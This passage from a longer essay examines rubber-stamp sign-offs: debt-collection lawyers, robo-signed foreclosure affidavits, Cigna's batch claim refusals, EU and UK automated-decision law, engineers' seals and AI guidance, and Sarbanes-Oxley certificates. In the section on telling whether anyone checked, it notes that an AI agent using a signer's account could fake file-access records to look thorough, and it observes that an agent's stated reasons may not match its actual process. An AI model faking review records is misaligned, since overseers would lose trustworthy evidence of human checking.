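The settlement's rules for future lawsuits probably mattered more than the money. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016) requires the lawyer on a case to log in to the debtor's account so that the software records the visit. The lawyer must then review original documents that show the debtor's name, part of the account number and the amount claimed. For other points, such as whether the debtor has gone bankrupt, the lawyer may rely on any method "proven to be historically reliable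 and accurate". The lawyer then certifies in the record that the suit complies with the order.

This division of labour is practical because a database search is likely to find a bankruptcy more reliably than a tired lawyer would. The order lets the lawyer rely on a search with a good track record, but the lawyer must personally read the documents that show whether there is a case at all. The login record can prove that the lawyer didn't read them, as Pressler's computer records did, though it can't prove that the lawyer did.

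### Foreclosure affidavits

Bank employees who signed foreclosure papers claimed even more explicitly to have checked. In about half of US states, a lender has to sue before it can take a borrower's house. It usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a written statement in which an employee swears to know the facts personally or from the lender's records. If the borrower does not dispute the affidavit, a judge can decide the case without a trial.

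Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. He testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed up to about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute. He did not read the affidavits through, and he signed them without a notary present, although the notary stated otherwise. A supervisor at JPMorgan Chase testified that a team of eight signed about 18,000 documents a month. Each signer had an average of over four minutes per document, but they too relied on other people to check the figures.

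The practice became known as robo-signing. In the autumn of 2010, GMAC and other large lenders suspended many foreclosures. A judge in Maine withdrew a ruling against Nicolle Bradbury that had relied on one of Stephan's affidavits, and ordered the lender to pay the costs of exposing the affidavit.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement covered many abuses besides false affidavits, and much of the money was relief on existing loans, so the total is a poor guide to what a false affidavit cost the servicers. The settlement required people who signed affidavits to have personal knowledge of the facts or to have reviewed the records. It also restricted signature stamps and banned volume-based pay that encouraged haste. The rule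 on pay seems more useful than the one on stamps, because anyone can sign a page by hand in two seconds without reading it.

### Why the false claim mattered when the debt was real

Lenders tended to describe the false affidavits as a procedural defect, since most of the borrowers had stopped paying. Pressler made a similar argument about Bock, who did not deny his debt and had not claimed that the creditor or the amount was wrong. If the legal work was poor, Pressler said, only Midland could have been harmed, because Midland had paid for it.

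McNulty replied that the law entitles a debtor to the truth about whether a lawyer reviewed the claim, though not to the review itself. A debtor who believes that a lawyer has studied the claim may hire one too, or accept a bad settlement because they can't afford to. He borrowed another court's example of a building manager who must warn the occupants of a fire. An occupant who gets no warning but smells smoke and walks out unharmed has still lost something the law promised.

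Suits signed in bulk also harm people who do not owe the money. According to the CFPB, most people the Hanna firm sued either settled or lost by default because they did not appear in court. The lawyer's check was therefore often the last one anyone made. Suppose a firm files 1,000 suits, 30 of them for the wrong amount or against the wrong person, and 900 defendants never respond. If the errors are spread evenly, 27 of the faulty suits end in judgments that a creditor can enforce against someone's wages.

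In the other 970 suits the debt is real, and an investigator who looked only at those would find nobody who had paid too much. But the signer falsely claimed to have checked all 1,000, so a judge can't tell the good suits from the bad. In the CFPB's case, the Hanna firm routinely dropped suits when the people it sued did respond. It abandoned over 40,000 suits after serving them, and people with lawyers were almost four times as likely to have their cases dropped. The CFPB believed that the firm often could not prove what it had alleged. The firm may sometimes have decided that a contested case would cost more than it was worth.

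### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, worked faster than Gulko. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that they had refused over 300,000 claims for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It had obtained internal company records with The Capitol Forum. The refusals took about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours if each had taken a minute. One medical director refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed.

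Cigna's PXDX system compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that the company's rules do not cover. A doctor could then sign the refusals in batches, on medical grounds, without opening a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 took ten seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. Many states require an insurer's medical directors to review patients' files, so the doctor's signature made the software's result look like the required review.

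Cigna replied that it used technology to verify the codes on common, inexpensive procedures and to pay doctors faster. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the review came after treatment. But a patient who has already been treated may still get the bill. Cigna's reply justifies using the software better than it justifies having a doctor sign the refusals. If the task is only to compare two codes, a computer can do it well and a doctor adds little. In that case, the insurer should say that the codes did not match, not that a doctor found the treatment medically unnecessary.

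It is hard to say how many of the refusals were wrong. The chair of a US House committee that asked Cigna for documents pointed to the company's Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance mainly for people over 65. ProPublica reports that members appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance and that about 80% of the appeals succeeded, so about 16 in every 100 refusals were reversed. The people who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't, and PXDX did not make decisions before treatment. Still, the figures suggest that a patient shouldn't assume a refusal followed careful study.

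Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in California in 2023. They argued that it had failed to give their claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed. He found it plausible that a health plan promising a decision by a medical director does not allow an algorithm to make that decision. He had to assume the allegations were true at that stage, so he did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done.

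Since January 2025, a California statute known as SB 1120 has barred AI tools and other algorithms from refusing care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another competent, licensed health professional may do so, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The statute sets no minimum time either, but a doctor who signs a batch of 50 refusals in ten seconds cannot have considered each patient's medical history.

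### European tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. A company may avoid the article altogether by putting a person into the process, which gives it an incentive to add someone who does very little.

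European regulators tried to close that gap in 2018 with guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. Under that guidance, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Gulko had the authority to reject a complaint and presumably the competence, but he did not have the relevant data in front of him.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA about her credit score. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

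Under the ruling, the test is how much the score determines the outcome, even if a person at the bank approves it. This makes it harder for lenders to rely on a nominal approval, but they still don't know how often they must disagree with a score. A careful loan officer and one who never reads the file might both follow a very accurate score 98% of the time.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to predict or assess someone's behaviour or circumstances. Ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

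The Act also relaxes the old restriction. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine if they tell the people affected and let them challenge the result and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Critics argue that requiring human oversight can shield a bad system from criticism. The change at least gives a British lender less reason to pretend that a person made a decision, because it can lawfully say that its software did.

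### How to tell whether anyone checked

Courts and regulators have mostly looked at how long the signer took, what they opened, whether they could say no and how often they did.

| Signer | Time per document | What the signer looked at | How often the signer said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, on collection letters | None | The general form only | Saw only unusual cases |
| Gulko, on Bock's lawsuit | 4 seconds | The draft and a data summary | 10 of 673 that day |
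| Hanna firm's lawyers (alleged) | Under a minute | Spelling and grammar | Unknown |
| Cigna's doctors | 1.2 seconds on average | No patient file | Unknown |

A very short review time is persuasive evidence that the signer did not review the work properly. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person reads about 16 words in four seconds and five in 1.2 seconds. In the appeal over Bock's case, the CFPB argued that four seconds would not be enough "under any conceivable standard", as insideARM reported. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the signer did review the work. If the online shop required ten minutes for each approval, its developer could open the refund code and leave it unread until the time had passed.

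A record of which files the signer opened is more informative, because it shows what the signer could have known. But an AI agent with access to the signer's account could easily fake this record by opening every document in a debtor's file and scrolling to the end. The result could look more thorough than most lawyers' records. The Hanna order dates from 2016 and is based on the assumption that a person is behind each login.

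Signers need the power to refuse, and in almost all of these cases they formally have it. Whether they use it depends on what happens to them when they do. A doctor who opens every file and falls 5,000 claims behind may have the authority to overrule the software but not feel free to use it.

The refusal rate is the hardest marker to interpret. Gulko rejected 1.5% of the complaints after staff and software had already removed many bad ones, so the low rate doesn't by itself show rubber-stamping. The rate is more informative when the number of faults is known, as in Anthropic's test of people approving dangerous commands.

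Pressler could have run a test like that by putting 20 complaints over debts that Midland had never bought into Gulko's queue. Gulko would probably have approved all 20, even if he had spent a minute on each, because neither screen showed the document that would have revealed the problem.

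## The engineer's seal on a design

In the debt-collection and insurance cases, judges and regulators looked at what the signer did after the document was finished. Engineering rules also cover what the signer did while the work was being done. In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, normally after a degree, several years of experience and two examinations. Each licensed engineer puts a personal seal, either physical or digital, on final plans, specifications and reports. The officials who issue building permits rely heavily on this seal. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Professional Engineering Guidance Document* (2026) quotes a county building official who asks engineers for their calculations, although most of his office isn't qualified to review them.

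An engineer may generally seal a design only if they had responsible charge of it, meaning they controlled the engineering while it was under way. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* that the engineer must be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". The engineer, or people under the engineer's supervision and control, must make the engineering decisions. Reviewing documents "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" is not enough. NSPE's definition is not itself law, because each state writes its own rules.

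The NSPE's definition conflicts with a common way of working with an agent. Suppose an agent designs a footbridge overnight. An engineer first sees the design in the morning, spends two days checking it and finds every calculation correct. A lawyer who checked a brief that thoroughly would probably have made a reasonable inquiry, but the engineer can't seal the design. To do so, the engineer would have had to set the loads and choose the type of structure first, then steer the work as it developed.

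A finished drawing shows what the designer chose, but often not what the designer assumed, rejected or forgot. If an AI agent designing a bridge assumed firm clay where the ground is loose sand, the drawings can be internally consistent and the bridge can still sink.

### How one rod became two

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel was about a year old. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals decision on whether the engineers should keep their licences, describes what went wrong.

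The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways, and each walkway had its own connections to the rods. Havens, the company making the steelwork, had trouble fabricating this and proposed two sets of rods instead, one from the roof to the upper walkway and the other from the upper walkway to the lower one.

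Two people hanging from a rope illustrate the difference. If both grip the rope, each holds only their own weight. If the lower person lets go and grabs the other's ankles, the upper person's hands have to hold the weight of both.

The walkways weighed 142,000 pounds together, or about 71,000 each. We can simplify by assuming that the rods held all of that weight in six equal shares and that the walkways were empty.

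| Load in pounds | One set of rods | Two sets of rods |
|---|---|---|
| Each connection on the lower walkway | 11,800 | 11,800 |
| Each connection on the upper walkway | 11,800 | 23,700 |
| Each rod where it meets the roof | 23,700 | 23,700 |

The change doubled the load on the upper connections but left the load on the roof and on the rods just below it the same. That may be why the change looked harmless. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, told a technician that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept".

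The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, concluded that even the original connections would have had only about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. After the change, an upper connection failed at no more than 31% of the load a connection designed to the code should have held.

Several people could have caught the error. Duncan had not done the necessary calculations when he assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound. Havens then sent in its shop drawings, the drawings a fabricator works from. A technician at the engineers' firm compared the sizes and materials with the design, and asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two. The firm's procedures required a detailed check of connections like these, but no engineer examined the upper connection. Duncan approved the drawings anyway, as did Jack Gillum, the firm's president,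 whose seal was on the structural plans.

An agent could do the technician's comparison on every drawing in minutes, but even a perfect comparison would not have shown that the connection was too weak, because somebody had to work out the load to see that.

Duncan testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. His drawings made them look finished and left out the loads Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed Duncan had designed them. *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014), written by an engineer and lawyer, concludes that because of this ambiguity, neither of them designed the connections. An engineer and an agent can easily repeat this mistake. The engineer may hand over a rough sketch of a connection, expecting the agent to work out the design, while the agent treats the sketch as a decision and draws it neatly.

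The firm had another chance when the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid the firm to recheck the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm reported that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, but it had checked only the roof steel. People who received the report had no reason to order another check.

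### A duty the engineer can't hand over

Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Duncan, Gillum and their firm. The Court of Appeals upheld the revocations but reversed one finding against Gillum, about the recheck of the atrium, because the board had not included that matter in the charges.

Gillum had argued that he could not accept responsibility for the shop drawings because another company's employees prepared them and he had no authority over those employees. The NSPE's definition also links responsibility to control. But under Missouri's statute, an engineer who sealed any plan for a project was responsible for the whole project unless they attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents. Gillum had attached none, so he was responsible for the shop drawings even though they did not exist when he applied his seal.

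The court called the duty "non-delegable", meaning that an engineer can give the work to others but still has to answer for how they do it, much as a lawyer who signs under Rule 11 has to apply their own judgement. Duncan and Gillum also argued that engineers customarily left such connections to fabricators, but the court replied that a custom could not override the statute. A court would presumably also reject the argument that everyone now lets agents design the connections.

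Gillum was also personally at fault. He sealed one of the crucial structural drawings without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had. The court approved a definition of gross negligence as "conscious indifference to a professional duty" and said that the level of care required rises with the potential for harm. A walkway above a hotel lobby therefore needs more than the quick look that might be enough for a garden shed.

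The board did not need to prove that any particular error had caused the collapse, because the engineers had breached their duty by the time their design went into the building. The court said the engineers could have lost their licences even if the walkways had stayed up. It also held that Duncan's assurance to the architect could count as misconduct whether he knew it was false or just had no basis for it. So an engineer who vouches for an agent's design without checking it can be disciplined even if the design turns out to be safe.

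### Sealing plans that someone else drew

Bruce Bird got into trouble with the same board for almost the opposite reason. The Supreme Court of Missouri's *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects* (2008) concerns plans for a warehouse and office in Independence. The architect who drew them wanted another $17,000 for changes the city had required, and refused to seal the plans until the builder paid. The builder hired Bird instead.

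Bird reviewed the architect's drawings, did structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure and moved a doorway. He then sealed every page. Nobody claimed that the final plans were substandard, but the board suspended his licence for three years because he had not supervised the architect.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision. The statute required engineers to seal documents "prepared" by them or under their immediate personal supervision, and the court pointed out that "prepared" does not mean "drafted". Engineers routinely copy standard details from textbooks and earlier drawings. Bird had prepared the plans in the statute's sense because he had reviewed them thoroughly and the record contained no evidence that he had failed to redo any necessary calculations. He had also accepted responsibility for all of the plans by sealing them without separating his work from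 the architect's. The court added that licensing exists to protect the public, not to keep architects from losing fee disputes.

The court distinguished the Hyatt case because the engineers there had failed to review and check drawings, not because they had failed to supervise. This is encouraging for an engineer who wants to adopt an agent's plans, because it suggests that a thorough check can make up for getting involved late.

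But the architect was licensed. Under the court's reading of a regulation in force when Bird sealed the plans, engineers still could not seal an unlicensed subordinate's work unless they had directly supervised it. An agent has no licence, so if it counts as a subordinate, *Bird* offers little help. If it counts as a tool, like drafting software, the engineer prepares the plans, and a review like Bird's may be enough. State boards usually call AI a tool, but they often describe the engineer's duties as if AI were an employee.

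### A checked report and unchecked plans

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review did both in its Case 24-2, about "Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence in writing. Engineer A's mentor, Engineer B, had always reviewed the drafts but had recently retired. A client asked for a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had observed for over a year, and for plans for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A used AI for the report and the plans.

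For the report, Engineer A gave the software the client's information, refined the draft with a few prompts and then reviewed it thoroughly. The review included comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. Engineer A sealed the report, which was clearly labelled as a draft. The client found it satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it.

Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The drafting tool was new to the market, and Engineer A had never used it. The client noticed misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required.

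The ethics board reached three conclusions:

- The use of AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text properly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out required technical citations.
- Using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself. Sealing and delivering them without maintaining responsible charge over the tool and its output was.
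- Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it. Engineers should consider disclosing it when it plays a significant role.

The last conclusion fits poorly with the board's discussion, which says that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the rule on giving credit. An engineer reading the case could defend either disclosing the use of AI or not. The client might have checked the plans more closely if Engineer A had said how they were produced, although the client found the faults anyway.

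The board was also more lenient about the report than the NSPE's definition suggests. Engineer A had gathered the information and directed the software, which counts as some involvement from the start. But he or she had supplied the information for the plans too. The main difference between the two jobs was how carefully Engineer A checked the result, so the board seems to have given more weight to checking than to involvement from conception.

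The board compared directing AI with directing an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, understand the results, and accept them only once they meet the engineer's own standards and the profession's. This advice is useful because firms already know how to supervise interns. But an intern produces a few drawings a week, remembers last month's correction, and can usually explain why a beam is where it is. An agent may produce fifty versions overnight, and the reasons it gives may not be what led to the drawing. The engineer would need to check the agent's work more closely than an intern's, and would have far more of it to check.

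The ethics board had ruled on design software before. In a 1990 case, it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided design if the documents had been prepared by them or by engineers under their direction and control. In a 1998 case, an engineer had bought a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that a person who had never designed a highway could just click on "Highways". The board said it was unethical to offer design services on that basis. An engineer who doesn't know how to design a highway can't check the software's design either.

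### Reproducing the output without the AI

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors has issued the most demanding state guidance on AI discussed here. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, approved on 16 July 2025, require engineers who use AI to keep responsible charge of all the work and to "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

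The guidelines also call for direct supervision of the work in progress and the final product. Engineers should give the AI only data that a licensee has verified, and keep records of the inputs, outputs and validation. They must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, which is close to what Al Viro wanted from people who submit kernel patches.

An engineer can easily apply the test of independent reproduction to a single beam. Suppose an agent chooses a steel beam that spans 20 feet, rests on a support at each end and carries 1,000 pounds on every foot of its length. The bending moment is greatest in the middle, where it equals the load per foot times the square of the span, divided by eight, which is 1,000 × 400 ÷ 8, or 50,000 foot-pounds. If the agent's calculation gives 25,000, the engineer knows within a minute that something is wrong.

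Suppose the agent tries 5,000 arrangements of beams and columns for a warehouse and recommends the one that uses the least steel. If an engineer needed two hours to analyse each, repeating the search would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. The guidelines rule out only AI, so the engineer could run a similar search with an ordinary optimisation program, but it might well produce a different frame.

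Whether the engineer can meet the test therefore depends on what "the output" includes. If it includes the claim that this frame is the lightest of the 5,000, the engineer probably can't reproduce it by hand. If it includes only the recommended frame and the calculations that show it is strong enough, a competent engineer could reproduce those in a few days with conventional software. The narrower reading makes more sense for a rule about public safety, because a roof that is too weak can kill people, while one that is heavier than necessary wastes the client's money. Under that reading, the engineer could truthfully certify that the frame meets the building code without certifying that no better frame exists.

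Reproducing the calculations isn't enough if they leave something out. Minimizing the amount of steel tends to push a design to the limit of every specified requirement and ignores any others. If nobody told the agent that snow drifts against the taller part of the building, it may well choose a frame that is too weak there. An engineer who reruns the calculations with the agent's list of loads will get the same results and won't discover the omission. It would be safer for the engineer to list the loads before seeing the design, as a lawyer might list the issues in a case before reading an agent's draft.

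The guidelines require the engineer to be able to reproduce the output, but they don't say the engineer must do so every time. This saves work but makes the rule harder to enforce, since an engineer can sincerely claim an ability that has faded through lack of practice. A board could test that ability by picking one connection from a sealed set of plans and asking the engineer to calculate it without AI.

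### Texas and the national examiners

Texas is less demanding. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) describes AI as a tool that engineers may use with oversight and review. They should check that the output is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, stay within their own competence and protect clients' data. The opinion does not require them to be able to reproduce the output independently or to keep special records, and it concludes that the existing rules are adequate.

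An engineer in Texas could therefore follow the AI guidance by reviewing the warehouse frame carefully, even if they couldn't have designed it themselves. The state's ordinary rules on sealing would still apply. The Texas approach is easier to follow and will probably need fewer updates as the tools change, but it gives engineers little guidance on how much review is enough.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which brings the state boards together, falls somewhere in between. Its delegates adopted a position statement on AI at their August 2025 meeting, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). The full text appears in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, engineers must perform independent checks before using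 AI output, and the results should be verifiable, with documented methods, data sources and assumptions. NCEES also urges boards to write their own rules. Idaho's board sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026 but noted that the state had not adopted it into law or rule.

A June 2026 article in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* offers a framework for people who investigate complaints. Its author, Chantell Cornett, is a public member of Arizona's board who has had a long career in construction and forensic engineering but is not a licensed engineer. Cornett argues that AI is a tool, that it is advancing faster than the law, and that it needs guardrails to be usable. Cornett recommends that firms start with administrative tasks, such as scheduling and summaries, before using AI on anything an engineer will seal.

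Cornett would have investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under suitable oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. These are better questions than whether the engineer used AI at all. But investigators would still need a standard for "suitable" oversight, and North Carolina's test at least gives them something to measure. The article also promotes a webinar with the slogan "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". Monitoring sounds like less than the NSPE expects, though this is only a slogan, and the newsletter carries a disclaimer that its articles don't necessarily reflect the council's policy.

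The council's next annual meeting, in August 2026, had little about AI on its agenda. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the papers for the meeting, lists 96 motions, none of which has AI in its title. The law-enforcement committee organised the webinar but proposed no rule on AI. It was more concerned about contractors on freelance websites who put real engineers' seals on work the engineers have never seen. It left the model rule on seals unchanged until someone works out what further security measures are needed.

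Lance Kinney, the executive director of the Texas board, chaired the council's licensure committee and gave it a presentation on rethinking the basic purposes of sealing. One possibility was to replace seals with a digital system that uses cryptographic keys and two-factor authentication, as online banking does. That would make seals harder to steal, but a building official would still not know whether the engineer had calculated the connections or only logged in to sign.

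### Adopting another engineer's design

Engineers sometimes have to finish a design whose author has died, left the firm or never held a licence in that state. The rules for this are designed for an engineer who arrives after someone else has done much of the work, so they may suit agents better than the comparison with interns does.

Missouri introduced such a rule in 2003, too late to apply to Bird. The rule, as the Supreme Court of Missouri quotes it, lets a successor take responsible charge by performing "all professional services" again. This includes building a complete file of design criteria, calculations and research into the building code, and making any necessary changes. The successor doesn't have to redo the drafting but must be able to prove that they did the rest. An engineer can therefore gain responsible charge of a design that already exists, which the NSPE's definition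 seems to rule out.

Utah's statute on engineers' seals, published by Counsel Stack, goes further. After a thorough review and any necessary corrections, an engineer may seal plans by another licensed engineer or architect, or by "a person exempt from licensure", someone the law allows to design without a licence. An AI agent isn't a person, so the statute doesn't literally cover its work. But it shows that at least one legislature accepts a thorough review after the fact, even when the original designer had no licence.

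Utah also lets an engineer seal only part of a plan, if they clearly identify which part. Idaho's board similarly lets engineers limit what a seal covers, for example by writing "Structural Only" beside it. An engineer who takes on a single beam must still make sure that someone has properly analysed its connections and the path the load takes beyond it. When a fabricator's engineer designs and seals the connections, the main engineer remains ultimately responsible for the overall design.

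Under rules like these, an engineer could let an agent draw the warehouse. The engineer would then list the loads, recalculate the frame and its connections, research the building code and keep the results in a file. A note beside the seal could say that the engineer was responsible for the structure and had recalculated it independently, which would tell a building official much more than a bare seal does. If no other engineer had sealed the connections, the note should not exclude them on the grounds that the agent had designed them, because no engineer would then have accepted responsibility for them. The Hyatt's connections failed after each side had left them to the other.

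The engineer would also save less time than the agent's speed suggests. Suppose designing the warehouse takes an engineer 120 hours without an agent, and adopting the agent's design properly takes 40. The engineer can then seal three warehouses in the time one used to take. If the agent produces ten designs a week, the firm needs 400 hours of checking a week, or ten full-time engineers.

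## The chief executive's certificate of a company's accounts

The chief executive of a large company can't check every transaction in its accounts, whereas an engineer with enough time could recalculate every connection in a warehouse. If the company records ten million transactions a year, spending one second on each would take her about 2,800 hours, or 69 working weeks. US law has nevertheless required her signature since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Under the act she certifies the accounts only as far as she knows, but she also certifies the company's system for catching errors.

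### The six clauses of section 302

Section 302 of the act covers companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The chief executive and chief finance officer must each certify six things in every annual and quarterly report.

| Clause | What the officer certifies | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer has reviewed the report | Checking |
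| 2 | To the officer's knowledge, the report has no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission | Correctness, limited by knowledge |
| 3 | To the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results | Correctness, limited by knowledge |
| 4 | The officers are responsible for internal controls, designed them so that material information reaches the officers, and evaluated them within the 90 days before the report | Acceptance of responsibility, and checking |
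| 5 | The officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by employees with a significant role in them | What the checking found |
| 6 | The report states whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation | What has changed since the checking |

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Internal controls are procedures, such as separation of duties, that prevent or catch errors and theft.

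The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the rule that put section 302 into effect, describes certifying as "reading and thinking critically about" each report, and estimates that this would add five hours of work to a foreign company's annual report. For a report of 250 pages, that is a little over a minute a page. At that speed, an officer can notice that a paragraph contradicts what she heard at last month's board meeting, but she can't trace a figure back to the invoices.

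Clause 3 covers more than compliance with accounting rules. A company can follow every rule and still give investors a false impression, and in the SEC's view an officer who certifies "fair presentation" vouches for the overall impression. The SEC also read clause 4 as covering the procedures for telling officers about non-financial events, such as a lawsuit or a factory fire. It did not prescribe a method for evaluating those procedures and only recommended that companies set up a committee to decide what to disclose.

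Taken literally, clause 4 means that the chief executive designed the controls personally, which few do. Companies now use more realistic wording. In a certificate reproduced by CapEdge, a database of company filings, the officer states that the two officers designed the controls "or caused" others to design them under their supervision.

Officers may not make even trivial changes to the prescribed wording. An officer with doubts about a Brazilian subsidiary can't add "except Brazil", whereas an engineer in Idaho can write "Structural Only" beside a seal. The officer must resolve the doubt, disclose the problem in the report or refuse to sign. The fixed text also prevents companies from hiding a disclaimer in small print, as one debt-collection firm did on the back of its letters.

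### The criminal certificate

Section 906, in the criminal part of the U.S. Code, requires a second, shorter certificate from the same two officers. They state that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition and results. Unlike the first certificate, this one contains no reference to the officers' knowledge, so it reads like a guarantee that the report is correct.

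The penalties cover only some false certificates. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. The difference between the two offences is unclear, because an officer who knowingly certifies a false report presumably does so on purpose. An officer who carelessly signs a false report commits neither offence.

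### Managers who certify upwards

The act requires only the two top officers to sign. To protect themselves, many officers collect signed statements, called sub-certifications, from the managers below them. IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003) reports a 2003 survey of 555 corporate finance officials. Over two-thirds had to certify information they supplied, most often account balances and specific notes to the accounts.

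Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, describes a later survey of about 100 companies. The most common number of people certifying upwards was 11 to 20, at 24% of companies, but 19% had more than 50. The people certifying usually included heads of divisions, accountants, tax and treasury staff and the company's top lawyer. Some certified the whole report and others only their own area.

Sub-certification resembles the chain of sign-offs on a kernel patch. Its advantage is that a claim comes from someone in a position to check it. The chief executive in Ohio can't know which sales contracts a German division's customers have signed, but the division's accountant may.

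However, the more managers certify, the more likely it is that at least one certifies something false. If each of 50 managers independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. Managers may also sign because the people below them have signed, and an employee who knows that a figure is false may feel that it's the boss's problem once the boss has certified it. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that with sub-certifications, responsibility may stop somewhere other than the top, or "no one knows where it stops". Sub-certifications don't replace the chief executive's own diligence. *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), by the law firm Carter Ledyard, observes that these documents have grown more detailed and complex every year, and asks what good they are.

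### HealthSouth and the advantage of not knowing

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals in Alabama, was the first chief executive charged under the act. The company had inflated its profits for about seven years, in a fraud of some $2.7 billion. According to PBS NewsHour's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including five former chief finance officers, all of whom testified against Scrushy. One of the five had secretly recorded him for the FBI.

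Scrushy's lawyers conceded the fraud but argued that "rats in the accounting department" had carried it out and hidden it from him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him of every charge.

A chain of sub-certifications would have helped little at HealthSouth, because the finance chiefs who would have signed near the top of it took part in the fraud. The certificate did have some effect on people who admitted what they knew. Weston Smith, one of the five finance chiefs, pleaded guilty in 2003 to charges that included certifying a false report.

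Scrushy's acquittal is weak evidence about the certificate, though it is often taken as a verdict on it. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the certification charge was only one of 36 and not central to the case. Jurors who doubted that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud would have been unlikely to convict him of knowingly certifying its results.

Scrushy fared worse in civil cases. The SEC (2007) announced that he had settled for $81 million and accepted a ban on running public companies, without admitting or denying the allegations. In a shareholders' suit, he again testified that he knew nothing, according to the Associated Press' *Scrushy Ordered to Pay $2.8 Billion* (2009). The judge needed only to decide what was more likely than not, and found that Scrushy had known of the fraud and participated in it. In 2011 Alabama's Supreme Court upheld the judgment of $2.876 billion,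 according to Midpage's *Scrushy v. Tucker*. That suit was about disloyalty, insider trading and undeserved pay, so Scrushy would have faced it even if he had never signed a certificate.

Scrushy's defence, true or not, shows that a certificate limited to what the signer knows can reward her for not finding out. Suppose a chief executive hears a rumour that one division is booking sales to customers who don't exist. If she investigates and the rumour is true, she has to disclose the fraud or commit a crime by signing. If she doesn't investigate, a statement that the accounts are correct "to my knowledge" may still be accurate.

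### Whether the duty to evaluate controls closes the gap

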